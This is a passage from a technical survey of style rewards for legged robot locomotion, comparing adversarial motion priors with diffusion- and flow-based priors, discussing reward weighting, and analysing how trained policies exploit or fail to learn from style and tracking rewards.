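| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| 13 style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
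| AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| 13 style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Escontrela and colleagues attributed the vibrating gait of the policy trained with only a task reward to inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and judged it too violent to try on the robot. This policy's power per unit of weight (cost of transport times speed) rises by only about 40 percent as its speed almost quadruples, so most of the energy evidently goes into the vibration at any speed. The AMP policy's power rises roughly in line with speed.

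A small difference in style reward can reverse the ranking of the two gaits. At 0.4 m/s, the vibrating policy leads by about 0.02 in the speed reward, which shrinks to 0.007 after multiplication by the task weight. The walking gait makes up this difference if its style reward is about 0.01 higher. The style reward can therefore exclude vibration without measuring naturalness accurately, as long as it distinguishes vibration from walking.

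The AMP policy moves 0.03 to 0.09 m/s slower than commanded, while the policy trained with the hand-written reward moves 0.01 to 0.08 m/s faster. Averaged over the four speeds, both miss by 0.06 m/s, and the vibrating policy misses by less than 0.02 m/s. AMP's slower speeds don't explain its efficiency, because its highest cost of transport (1.12) is still well below the lowest for the hand-written reward (1.37).

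On the real robot, the AMP policy changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. It also followed a course with sharp turns, at speeds and turning rates that the recordings don't contain. Escontrela and colleagues think the policy is efficient because it learned from a dog's gaits, which evolved to save energy. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because any smooth walk would use far less energy than a vibration, whether or not it came from a dog.

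The paper's title calls motion priors "good substitutes for complex reward functions", but the experiment compares AMP with only one hand-written reward on one robot. That reward has no power term, so it wasn't designed to minimize the quantity being compared. Hand-designed rewards can also do better. On a similar quadruped, Kordos and colleagues used an energy penalty and limits to more than halve the cost of transport obtained with a reward in this style, without any motion data. The AMP result shows that a few seconds of recordings can replace a standard list of penalties, but not that recordings work better than penalties in general.

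### A similar test on a humanoid

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more recent check in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 with a hand-written reward, then trained it again with an added AMP reward, which was based on 127 clips of people walking and had a weight of 0.1. They compared cost of transport only within matching speed ranges because the two sets of policies walked at different speeds.

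| Forward commands, three training runs each | Hand-written reward | With AMP added |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | 0.564 | 0.498 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.110 | 0.256 |
| Episodes without progress | 0.02% | 15.95% |

AMP reduced energy use by about 12 percent, a much smaller reduction than on the quadruped. The velocity error more than doubled, and the robot failed to make progress in about one episode in six. The failure rate varied widely between training runs. Choi and colleagues attributed the tracking error and the failures to slower acceleration toward the commanded speed. When they also tilted gravity early in training, so that the robot learned as if on a gentle downhill slope, failures fell to 4.6 percent and the cost of transport fell to 0.459.

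AMP also changed how the robot's joints divided the work. The robot pushed off with its ankles at the end of each step, doing about seven times as much push-off work as it did without AMP. The knees' share of the positive work done by the hips, knees and ankles fell from 31 to 17 percent, close to the human figure. The ankles' share doubled but reached only 11 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The discriminator receives no information about forces or power, so this change came entirely from matching how people move.

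On a real G1, adding AMP to the hand-written reward lowered the cost of transport by 10 percent walking forward, 19 percent backward and 17 percent sideways. These figures come from one policy for each reward and two to six walks in each direction.

### How roboticists use AMP on humanoids

AMP remained common in humanoid research in 2025 and 2026, but mostly as an addition to hand-written rewards. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui et al., 2026) combines it with 14 hand-written terms on the Noetix N2, a humanoid 1.2 meters tall. *TAGA* (2026), a system for walking over difficult terrain, adds AMP to terms for posture, joint movement, foot contact and safety. A reward for matching human walking can't cover everything a robot needs, such as keeping its motors within their limits.

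The style reward often has a small weight. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the weight works out to 0.06 for walking, compared with 0.8 for the task reward. *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses style weights of 0.40 for one skating gait and 0.45 for another. Weights from different systems aren't directly comparable because the rewards they multiply have different ranges.

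Adding AMP to a hand-written reward can improve more than the gait's appearance. When Shen and colleagues removed it, their robot's gait became lopsided. The average difficulty level it reached on simulated stairs fell from 5.76 to 4.74, and the real robot lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. They also had to spend longer tuning the other reward terms. *T-GMP* (2026) similarly reports that a style reward makes training much less sensitive to the exact reward weights.

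*Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang et al., 2026) found an even larger effect with a G1 that uses a depth camera to cross obstacles. The table shows the simulated robot's success rates.

| Terrain | With AMP | Without AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 100% | 100% |
| Stairs, going down | 99.95% | 98.39% |
| Stairs, going up | 100% | 0% |
| Platform, going up | 100% | 0% |
| Large box | 100% | 13.75% |

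AMP made almost no difference on easy terrain, but without it the robot never climbed the stairs or the platform. The recordings probably help the policy find a usable stepping motion that random exploration would miss. The size of the effect may also depend on the other reward terms, which Zhu and colleagues chose for a system with AMP and which might not suit one without it.

Reference motions don't always come from people. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) uses about 19 minutes of walking generated by a conventional controller that plans movements with a model of the robot. The style reward favors motion that resembles the controller's, which the robot can perform but which isn't necessarily humanlike. Zhu and colleagues mix such data with human recordings.

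Designers have also changed the discriminator's input. *TTT-Parkour* and *Hiking in the Wild* use short sequences of states instead of single transitions, to capture more of how a movement develops. The roller-skating system uses five frames at a time. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that AMP's features describe only how the body moves and leave out momentum and contact forces. They give the discriminator those quantities instead, taken from computed motions. Their robot withstood pushes 16.7 percent stronger than an AMP policy could and recovered in about half the time.

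Running is harder to combine with walking. When Zhu and colleagues trained one policy for both, it learned a fast walk with long strides instead of a run, so they trained the two gaits separately. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy for both gaits and for getting up after a fall. Its locomotion discriminator also receives the commanded speed, which determines whether it compares the robot with a walking clip or a running clip. A second discriminator takes over when the body tilts too far, so the robot can learn to get up without losing style reward for not walking. Training uses three clips in total, and the policy works on a real G1.

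Wu and colleagues instead train running and jumping without AMP. They argue that human recordings of such movements are limited and that the style reward would keep the robot from using its full strength. The other two teams succeeded with running, which suggests that the problem is more the choice of data than fast movement itself.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid adversarial training in *HuMBLE*, a project of the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. They argue that it is sensitive to reward scale and discriminator design, and that a style reward gives designers only indirect control over the motion. They train a policy to track about three hours of human locomotion, then train a second policy to produce the same movements from a velocity command alone. Further training widens the range of commands, while continued tracking preserves the style. The resulting policies run on two versions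 of the Atlas humanoid and on the G1. The benchmark is a policy trained without human data, so the results don't show how AMP would have performed on the same robots.

Another response is to keep the style reward but stop training the discriminator against the policy. *FMP* (2026) and similar methods derive the reward from a generative model that is pretrained on the recordings and stays fixed while the policy trains.

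## Style rewards from pretrained diffusion and flow models

AMP requires a new discriminator and the original recordings for each new policy. A designer can instead train a *generative model*, which learns to produce new motion resembling the recordings, then freeze it and use it to compute the style reward for many tasks.

### Why a trained discriminator can't be reused

A discriminator learns only to distinguish the recordings from one policy's motion. Training doesn't determine its output for movements that appear in neither. A new policy begins by flailing, so most of its early movements are of this kind. If the old discriminator happens to score a strange movement highly, the new policy can learn that movement, and the score is never corrected because the discriminator is no longer being trained.

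*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by freezing the discriminator from a finished AMP run and training a new policy with it on the same task. Simulated characters had to reach a target in one of twelve styles, such as walking with high knees or like a zombie. A separate classifier recognized the intended style 96 percent of the time with ordinary AMP but only 21 percent with the frozen discriminator. The new policy exploited the discriminator's errors, so the discriminator became worse at telling the policy's motion from the data, even though that motion looked unnatural.

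### Learning motion by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, the designer adds random noise to recorded clips and has a network predict that noise. The noised version of a clip x at level i is

x_i = a_i × x + b_i × ε

where ε is the noise and a_i² + b_i² = 1. At low levels, a_i is close to 1 and the motion stays clear. At the highest level, almost nothing but noise remains. Generation runs the other way, from pure noise to a clean motion.

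*Flow matching* connects noise and data by a straight line:

x_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × x

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean motion). The network learns the line's direction, x − ε. Many lines pass through the same point, so it learns their average direction there. Following these directions in small steps turns noise into motion, usually in fewer steps than diffusion needs.

The added noise also helps the network handle unfamiliar motion. Recordings cover a tiny part of the space of possible movements, and adding noise spreads them over much more of it. The network therefore learns about motion that is some distance from the recorded data, without needing samples from any policy.

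*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to learn an *energy function*, which assigns each movement a single number. In NEAR, that number rises as the movement gets closer to the recordings. The method learns one function for each noise level. The noisiest function gives some guidance even for very poor motion, while the least noisy is precise but reliable only near the recordings. Training starts with the noisiest function and moves to a less noisy one whenever the policy's return improves by a set percentage. If the return drops, training moves back to a noisier function.

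With 74 walking clips, NEAR and AMP had the same pose error (0.51), and NEAR's motion was closer to the recordings in smoothness. With one clip of a spinning kick, NEAR's error was 0.78 against 0.58 for AMP. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the data, which is difficult with one clip, while a discriminator only has to classify. Although NEAR's network was frozen, its reward function changed with the noise level, and the reward often dropped at these changes because the new function was unreliable for some of the policy's motion. For walking and running, a single fixed noise level worked about as well.

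### Noise-prediction error as a reward

Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), the method of Mu and colleagues, uses several noise levels at once. The *score* in its name is the direction in which a noisy motion becomes more likely, which the predicted noise indicates. At each time step, the reward calculation works as follows:

1. It takes the last ten frames of the character's motion.
2. It makes three noised copies, at levels 22, 15 and 8 out of 50.
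3. The frozen diffusion model predicts the noise in each copy.
4. The reward is exp(−w × average of |predicted noise − added noise|² / μ_i), where w sets the strictness and μ_i is a running average of the error at level i.

Suppose the character's motion is a natural walk plus a vibration v. If the network recovers the walk perfectly, its noise prediction includes the vibration and is wrong by (a_i/b_i) × v, so the squared error is (a_i/b_i)² × |v|². With a standard noise schedule, the factor (a_i/b_i)² is roughly 1.4 at level 22, 3.7 at level 15 and 14 at level 8. The lowest level is therefore the most sensitive to jitter, as Mu and colleagues also observed. But its predictions are less reliable when the motion is far from the data, so the higher levels are useful. Dividing by μ_i keeps the lowest level from dominating.

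Earlier methods of this kind picked one noise level at random for each reward, which made the reward erratic. When Mu and colleagues tried this on a backflip, the character tended to stand still or fall backward, with a position error of 0.195 meters. With three fixed noise levels, it completed the flip with an error of 0.069 meters. Across six single-clip skills, SMP and AMP had the same average error (0.046 meters), while AMP with a frozen discriminator had an error of 0.246 meters.

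The table shows returns on tasks, where 1 is the maximum. One frozen SMP model, trained on running motions, served the first three.

| Task | No style reward | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a target | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Matching a speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

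For the last task, the model learned from three seconds of recorded walking, jogging and running, and the policy still followed speeds from 1.2 to 6.8 m/s. The model can also generate the poses from which episodes start, so policy training doesn't need the recordings. The larger network makes each reward slower to compute. One styled policy took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for AMP.

### A reference made from the robot's own motion

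Flow-Matching Motion Prior (FMP) uses its frozen model to produce a motion for the policy to track. At each time step, *FMP* computes the reward in four stages:

1. It takes the robot's last ten frames, which cover 0.2 seconds.
2. It mixes them with noise, giving the motion a weight of τ_s and the noise a weight of 1 − τ_s. The number τ_s is the *projection time*.
3. The flow model turns the mixture back into a clean motion in four steps.
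4. The reward is exp(−κ × e / ē), where e is the average squared difference between the robot's motion and the clean one, and κ sets the strictness.

The scale ē is the average error early in training, and it stays fixed after 50 million samples. With κ = 6, a policy with this error receives a reward of 0.002. The reward rises to 0.05 at half that error and to 0.55 at a tenth of it.

FMP's reward has the form of a tracking reward, but nobody has to choose a clip or align it in time. SMP's reward also amounts to tracking, since its noise-prediction error is proportional to the squared distance between the robot's motion and the model's one-step estimate of a clean version. That estimate averages all the clean motions that fit, so it can blend two different movements. FMP takes several steps and ends at one specific motion, which a designer can look at.

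The projection time determines how much of the robot's motion the reference keeps. Near 1, there is almost no noise, so the reference matches what the robot just did and the reward carries no information. Near 0, the noise erases the motion and the reference is a random sample from the model, which might step with the left leg while the robot steps with the right. Intermediate values remove the details but keep the posture and direction of travel. FMP uses values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task.

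*FMP* tests how well this corrects jitter, exaggerated movements and falls. Jitter disappears almost completely because it resembles the added noise. Exaggerated movements and falls persist through the whole 0.2 seconds, and the reference corrects them only partly. The method may therefore be better at removing vibration than a smooth but odd posture.

### Locomotion, boxes and tennis on a G1

*FMP* compares style rewards on two locomotion tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, using a single running sequence as data. The table gives the Fréchet distance from the recordings, scaled so that 1 is the distance between two separate parts of the recordings.

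| Style reward | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, discriminator frozen after the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP | 5.42 | 4.04 |

All the policies completed the tasks about equally well. A frozen discriminator left the motion farther from the data than no style reward did, while the two frozen generative models removed most of the distance. AMP, which trains a discriminator for each task, still came closest. The distance compares single poses, so it is a poor measure of vibration or timing.

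A general prior has no information about when a movement is appropriate. A well-formed tennis swing counts as natural under it even if the ball has already passed. FMP can therefore give its model the *task context* as an additional input. For carrying a box, the context is the positions of the box and the goal. For tennis, it is the contact point, the direction of the shot and the time until contact.

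The box-carrying data contained 56 clips totaling about five minutes. With the task reward alone, the robot placed the box correctly in 43 percent of episodes, and the result varied widely between training runs. Adding a general FMP prior raised the rate to 55 percent, and a context-conditioned one raised it to 83 percent. The distance from the data fell from 352 with the task reward alone to 100 with the general prior and 69 with the conditioned one, but even the best policy still moved quite differently from the recordings. The test didn't include AMP or SMP.

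Tennis is harder because the reward for the swing applies only within about 0.1 seconds of contact. The models learned from 500 strokes reconstructed from video. The landing error in the table covers only balls the simulated robot hit.

| Style reward | Balls hit | Commanded stroke, hit cleanly | Landing error (m) | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 6.2 | 311 |
| AMP, general | 3% | 1% | 6.8 | 9.0 |
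| SMP, general | 2% | 1% | 8.3 | 37.7 |
| FMP, general | 7% | 6% | 6.9 | 32.3 |
| AMP, with context | 59% | 34% | 0.82 | 5.6 |
| SMP, with context | 80% | 38% | 0.43 | 17.9 |
| FMP, with context | 81% | 48% | 0.44 | 14.5 |

Context mattered far more than the type of prior. General AMP produced motion close to the data but hit almost nothing. With context, FMP and SMP were nearly equal, and FMP's lead on the commanded stroke was within the variation between training runs.

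Policies for all these tasks also ran on a real G1 without further training. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot, the box and the ball. *FMP* reports no success rates for these demonstrations.

### Learning which recordings fit the situation

FMP's context has to be available in the data, so its developers had to mark the moment of contact in every tennis stroke. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids such labels. During training, the method records which of the policy's movements earned more reward than expected in each situation. From these, a network learns to score how well any recorded motion fits a given context. The scores weight the recordings used to train a small *adapter*, which adjusts the prior's output to the context. The network learned to give higher scores to long walking clips when the target was close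 in front, and to fast running when it was distant.

Across five simulated tasks, adding this raised AMP's return by 8 to 64 percent and SMP's by 2 to 16 percent. It also made AMP less dependent on the mix of clips. Repeating each walking clip 100 times in the data lowered AMP's return by 11.5 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for the context-aware version.

The fit scores don't explain all of the gain. When a character dribbled a ball, AMP's return was 319 and the full method's was 456, but an adapter that weighted all recordings equally reached 441, so much of the benefit came from giving the discriminator the context. On dodging, equal weights gave almost no benefit (430 against 424 for AMP), while the full method reached 458.

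Mo and colleagues measured returns but left a direct evaluation of motion quality to future work, so the characters may have moved less naturally. Their adapter also keeps learning from the recordings while the policy trains, so even on top of a frozen SMP model, the reward again changes during training and the designer has to keep the data.

Their baselines also suggest that AMP can learn to dodge when the task is easier. In the earlier result, with balls at 20 to 25 m/s, AMP scored only 0.23 to SMP's 0.73. With balls at 12 to 15 m/s, AMP earned a return of 424, close to SMP's 447.

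### Optimizing against a fixed model

Unlike an ideal AMP discriminator, a frozen model gives a movement about the same score no matter how often the policy repeats it, so the style reward doesn't encourage variety. Mu and colleagues report that SMP policies tend to settle on a few skills, especially with large datasets. With FMP, the reference also starts from the policy's own motion, which reinforces whatever the policy already does. One of the three context-conditioned tennis policies responded to almost every command with a forehand.

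The projection time τ_s affects how evenly policies play the two strokes. *FMP* measures the imbalance on a scale from 0 (both played equally well) to 1 (only one played). It was 0.24 at τ_s = 0.2, where the reference mostly follows the command, and 0.73 at τ_s = 0.8, where the reference mostly follows the robot.

An explicit reference also lets the designer choose which parts of the body to reward. In a test with 14 walking styles, rewarding only the legs kept the legs' distance from the data at 9, but the upper body's distance rose from 17 to 735. The robot still reached every goal. The model hadn't changed, so even a good prior doesn't constrain anything the reward leaves out.

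There is clear evidence that policies exploit frozen discriminators, but no comparable failure has appeared with frozen diffusion or flow models. This is probably because training on noised data gives these models sensible outputs for motions close to the recorded ones, where a discriminator's output can be arbitrary. However, the experiments with diffusion and flow models weren't designed to search for exploits. They mostly measured how closely body positions matched the data, and the models score similar features. A policy that exploited something outside those features, such as contact forces, could still score well on both the metric and the style reward.

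FMP also penalizes abrupt changes in action in every task, and Mu and colleagues add such a penalty for the real robot. In box carrying, FMP ends an episode when the robot's posture or the box's position leaves the range of the recordings, because the reference is no longer meaningful there.

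## What naturalness costs in task performance

Adding a style reward can lower the task score or raise it. Choi and colleagues' simulated G1 followed velocity commands less than half as accurately with AMP as without it, while Zhu and colleagues' G1 climbed stairs with AMP that it never managed without it. How much the task score drops depends largely on whether the recordings contain a motion that does the task. If they do, the style reward may lower the score little or not at all. If a suitable natural motion exists but the recordings lack it, imitating them conflicts with doing the task. For some tasks, no person or animal moves in a suitable way, so more recordings wouldn't help.

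### Speed commands outside the recordings

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of missing data on a simulated humanoid that had to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 m/s. The task reward was

exp(−0.25 × (target speed − actual speed)²)

and the style and task rewards each had a weight of 0.5. Only the motion data differed.

| Motion data | Length | Task return (maximum 1) |
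|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 0.63 |

Policies trained with only walking data walked at every command and never reached the higher speeds. Policies trained with only running data couldn't slow down enough for the lower speeds. By the formula above, a character that matched every command up to 1.1 m/s and never moved faster would average 0.47, close to the walking-only policies' 0.46. Even the policies trained with mixed data lost 0.10, perhaps in turns, so the walking-only policies' real top speed was probably somewhat higher than 1.1 m/s.

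The walkers moved slower than commanded because going faster would have reduced their style reward. Under an ideal discriminator, a policy that matches the data earns a style reward of 0.75, which adds 0.375 to its total after weighting. At a command of 3 m/s, walking at 1.1 m/s earns a task reward of 0.41 and a total of 0.58. An unnatural run at exactly 3 m/s, with no style reward, totals 0.50. The discriminator can easily recognize such a run because its features include pelvis speed and no walking clip is that fast.

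At a command of 5 m/s, the run should score 0.50 and the walk 0.39, yet the policies walked. A likely reason is that speeding up gradually gains almost nothing at first. Going from 1.1 to 2 m/s raises the weighted task reward by 0.04, while leaving the range of the walking data can lose up to 0.375. Training can therefore settle on a walk even where a run would score higher.

Characters imitating slow styles did much better on slow tasks. When the target speed was always 1 m/s, the task return was 0.94 for the zombie style and 0.89 for the stealthy walk.

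The data can also lack a combination of movements. In another test, the character had to walk at a commanded speed while raising one hand to a commanded height, but no clip showed anyone walking and waving at once.

| Motion data | Return for heading and speed | Return for waving |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With only waving data, the character shuffled clumsily as it followed its heading. With both kinds of data, it scored about 0.06 lower on each objective than with the better single dataset, and it still moved unnaturally when the hand target was high.

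A policy that tracks one fixed clip has even less freedom. When Zhang and colleagues rotated a hurdle 40 degrees one way, their tracker succeeded in 81 percent of trials; the other way, it succeeded in 49 percent. The same tracker succeeded in every trial when its references were generated for the terrain.

### How the weights decide between two gaits

Suppose a degenerate gait matches the commanded speed exactly but earns no style reward, while a slow natural walk earns a task reward of 0.3 and a style reward of 0.75. The table gives their totals under two pairs of weights, the first of which Escontrela and colleagues used for their quadruped.

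| Gait | Task reward | Style reward | Total with style 0.65, task 0.35 | Total with style 0.2, task 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate gait | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | **0.80** |
| Slow natural walk | 0.3 | 0.75 | **0.59** | 0.39 |

The slow walk wins with the first pair and the degenerate gait with the second. If the weights add up to 1, the two gaits tie when the style weight is

task gap / (task gap + style gap) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.75) = 0.48

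A natural run that matched the command would receive a task reward of 1.0 and a style reward of 0.75, beating both gaits at either setting. But it can receive that style reward only if the recordings include running.

The quadruped's vibrating gait earned only about 0.02 more speed reward than walking, so with the same style gap of 0.75, a style weight of 0.03 would be enough to favor walking. A single policy usually has to follow both easy and hard commands. A weight of 0.1 would prevent vibration at low speed but still allow a degenerate gait at high speed. A weight of 0.65 would prevent both but keep the robot slow.

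### When a style reward improves the task

Shen and colleagues measured how difficult a terrain their simulated humanoid could cross with and without AMP. The robot moved to a harder level whenever it covered more than half of the required distance. The other two terrains show a gain similar to the one described earlier for stairs.

| Terrain | Average level with AMP | Average level without AMP |
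|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5.76 | 4.74 |
| Slope | 5.84 | 4.89 |
| Curbs and cobblestones | 5.89 | 4.32 |

The commanded forward speed was at most 0.8 m/s, so walking was usually enough for the task. AMP also made training faster. But other parts of the system mattered more than the style reward. The levels fell to between 3.4 and 3.8 without the training loss that teaches the network to estimate the robot's state and the terrain from noisy sensor readings. An older method with the same AMP data reached only 4.3 to 4.7.

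A prior can help most when the task reward is too rare to guide learning. In *FMP*'s tennis task, the prior conditioned on the incoming ball helped because it guided the approach and the backswing, neither of which earns the reward for hitting the ball.

Part of the loss in task performance can also come from how a method scores naturalness. In Mu and colleagues' steering test, AMP lowered the task return, while their pretrained diffusion prior did not. But across the tasks that Peng and colleagues compared, AMP performed about as well as policies trained without motion data.

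### Ways to avoid a fixed weight

Designers can change the reward weights during training. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), which uses AMP on a humanoid, sorts its other rewards into groups with adjustable coefficients for this purpose. A schedule can focus training on one objective at a time, but the designer has to choose several weights and when to switch between them.

**Multiplying the rewards.** For locomotion, *FMP* uses

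total = task × (β + (1 − β) × style) × smoothness

where β is the share of the task reward that the robot keeps when its style reward is zero. With a weighted sum, a robot can collect style reward while ignoring the task. With a product, it gets nothing if its task reward is zero. For the two gaits in the weight calculation, and with smoothness at 1, the degenerate gait earns β and the slow walk earns 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.25β), so the slow walk wins if β is below 0.24. But if β is close to zero, a beginner whose motion is still far from the data receives almost no reward for progress on the task.

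For tennis and box carrying, *FMP* trains one critic (value network) each for task, style and smoothness. The learning algorithm compares a critic's estimate of future reward with what happened to find each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. *FMP* rescales each set of advantages to the same average and spread, then adds them using weights. The designer still has to choose these weights, but they express the importance of each objective instead of compensating for different units. Multiplying every task reward by ten, for example, would leave the rescaled advantages unchanged. Rescaling is useful in tennis, where the style reward arrives at every step and the reward for a hit is rare.

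**Style under a task constraint.** Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, let the designer state how much task performance the robot may give up. Their method, ConsMimic, maximizes the style return while keeping the task return above a fraction α of the best achieved so far:

1. The policy trains on the task reward alone. Its average return becomes the first benchmark.
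2. The style reward is switched on, and separate critics supply an advantage for task and style.
3. The policy learns from σ(λ) × task advantage + (1 − σ(λ)) × style advantage, where σ(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ). At λ = 0 the two count equally, and at λ = 2 the task gets 88 percent of the weight.
4. If the task return falls below α times the benchmark, λ rises. If the return is above that level, λ falls.
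5. Whenever the policy beats the benchmark, the benchmark rises to match.

Wen and colleagues tested a simulated GR1 humanoid on stairs and stepping stones, using reference motions recorded on flat ground. With a fixed style weight of 0.5, the robot imitated the motions well but failed on both terrains. ConsMimic came close to the task reward of a policy trained without style, and it imitated the recordings better than any fixed-weight policy that could do the task.

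On a real ANYmal quadruped walking at 2 m/s, a policy trained with ConsMimic did 1,143 joules of mechanical work per run, compared with 1,337 for one trained on the task alone. Its feet also stayed in the air longer, for 0.37 seconds per step instead of 0.28. The energy saving is uncertain because the standard deviations for work were about 500 joules and the robot made only eight rounds.

The fraction α is easier to interpret than a weight, but it limits only average performance. With α at 0.9, a policy could fail completely on a tenth of its commands if it did perfectly on the rest. Wen and colleagues point out that the method can't separate the useful features of a demonstration from the harmful ones.

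*Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) notes that policies with several skills often have difficulty tracking velocity accurately while performing each skill in its own style. One response is to vary the style reward with the situation. Kordos and colleagues describe an earlier system that enables or disables its limits on foot air time and ground contacts depending on how flat the terrain is.

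Lu and colleagues trained one policy to walk, run and get up, using one discriminator for locomotion and another for recovery. They report switching from the locomotion discriminator to the recovery one at a tilt of about 37 degrees, but their formula gives about 66. The locomotion discriminator's training examples depend on the commanded speed. If v̂ is that speed divided by the maximum, the discriminator receives a running example with probability v̂ and a walking example otherwise, so either gait can earn style reward at half the maximum speed. The real G1 followed commands of up to 3 m/s. Lu and colleagues don't compare this policy with one trained without a style reward, so it is unknown how much the style reward reduces speed or accuracy, if at all.

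### When no recorded motion fits

In one of Wen and colleagues' simulated tasks, ANYmal had to move sideways at up to 2 m/s, but the demonstrations mostly showed forward trotting. Dogs don't normally run sideways, so recording more of them would be unlikely to help. ConsMimic kept the task reward close to that of a policy trained without style and still took some of its movement from the trot.

Designers can also switch off the learned style reward, as Wu and colleagues do for running and jumping. They use AMP most heavily for goose-stepping, with an effective style weight of 0.18 against 0.7 for the task, because that gait is meant to look straight-legged. They report that using AMP selectively outperforms applying it to all five gaits.

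When AMP is turned off, hand-written constraints on the robot's movement replace the one learned from human motion. The running policy earns reward for following a sine wave at the hips and knees, with a stride of 0.4 seconds. The jumping policy follows a script of five phases: squat, takeoff, flight, landing and standing.

Another option is to compute the missing motion. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a simplified physical model of their robot to generate 180,000 short movements, or 15.5 hours of motion, in eight minutes. A network learned to turn codes for these movements into joint torques. The final policy chooses codes and adds its own corrections, so it can produce motions beyond the flat-ground ones in the data.

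Kang and colleagues also trained versions with five gaits. Trotting was stable and efficient, while bounding succeeded more often at high speed and on high steps. The final policy uses both. On the real robot, it trotted down a staircase at a commanded 1 m/s and bounded over stairs at 4.3 m/s. It peaked at 4.25 m/s while clearing a 60-centimeter step, and reached 6 m/s just before landing from a jump down three steps. Falling the 90 centimeters of that staircase would by itself produce a downward speed of 4.2 m/s, so the 6 m/s isn't a running speed. Kang and colleagues didn't test a version with a style reward, but their comparison of gaits suggests that a prior built only from trotting would have made the high steps harder to cross.

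## How policies exploit style and tracking rewards

Even when the recordings contain a suitable motion, a policy can fail to learn it. For example, a character that should roll might lie still on the ground, or a robot that should turn on the spot might just stand there. This can happen for two reasons. In *exploitation*, the bad motion earns a higher total reward than the intended one, so the designer has to change the reward. In an *optimization failure*, the intended motion would earn more, but training never reaches it, and better exploration or different starting poses might fix this.

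The direct test is to score both motions with the same reward over a whole episode. This requires care with AMP because the discriminator trains on the policy's recent motion and learns to give it a low score. Another test is to start training from a policy that already has the skill. If the policy drifts away from that skill, some other behavior earns more reward. Researchers rarely report either test, so most conclusions rely on indirect evidence.

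### Lying still and shuffling forward

The AMP character that held a fixed pose instead of rolling was trained with a discriminator that had no velocity features. Peng and colleagues still gave the discriminator pairs of consecutive poses, but the poses in each pair may have differed too little for it to detect the missing motion. At 30 frames per second, a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radians between frames, so a motionless joint differs from the recording by 0.1 radians in the pose features but would differ by 3 radians per second in velocity features. The gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply with its input, which makes the smaller difference easy to miss. Lying still also didn't end the episode, because Peng and colleagues usually end episodes when anything but the feet touches the ground but had to switch this rule off for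 rolling.

The policy probably exploited the trained discriminator, since an ideal discriminator would give almost no reward for a pose repeated all episode. Peng and colleagues don't report scores for the two motions, but adding velocities largely fixed the problem. With velocities, AMP's pose error on the roll was 0.088 meters, close to tracking's 0.072 meters.

Velocity features didn't prevent the front-flip failure, where the character shuffled forward instead, and its pose error barely varied across three training runs. Suppose the shuffle earns a style reward of 0.2 per step, which adds up to 120 over 20 seconds (600 steps). An attempted flip that earns 0.6 per step but ends in a fall after one second earns only 18, while repeated successful flips would earn 360. With these numbers, the shuffle is an optimization failure, because flipping earns the most reward but the first attempts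 earn less than shuffling. Peng and colleagues also describe it as a local optimum.

One remedy is to reward the rotation explicitly. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) got a real humanoid to flip forward on command. Its task reward sets a target trunk pitch that rises through a full turn, and adds a bonus for landing on the feet. AMP failed in simulation with the same task reward, so specifying the rotation wasn't enough by itself.

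AMP also failed when Zhang and colleagues trained a robot to get up from the floor. The robot bent its body and propped itself on its head. It could receive up to 2 per step in task reward for an upright trunk and 1 for stable standing. A standing robot receives both in full, and a robot on its head can't receive the second, so getting up should have had the higher task reward. This suggests an optimization failure, although Zhang and colleagues also mention retargeting errors and exploitation of the task reward as possible causes.

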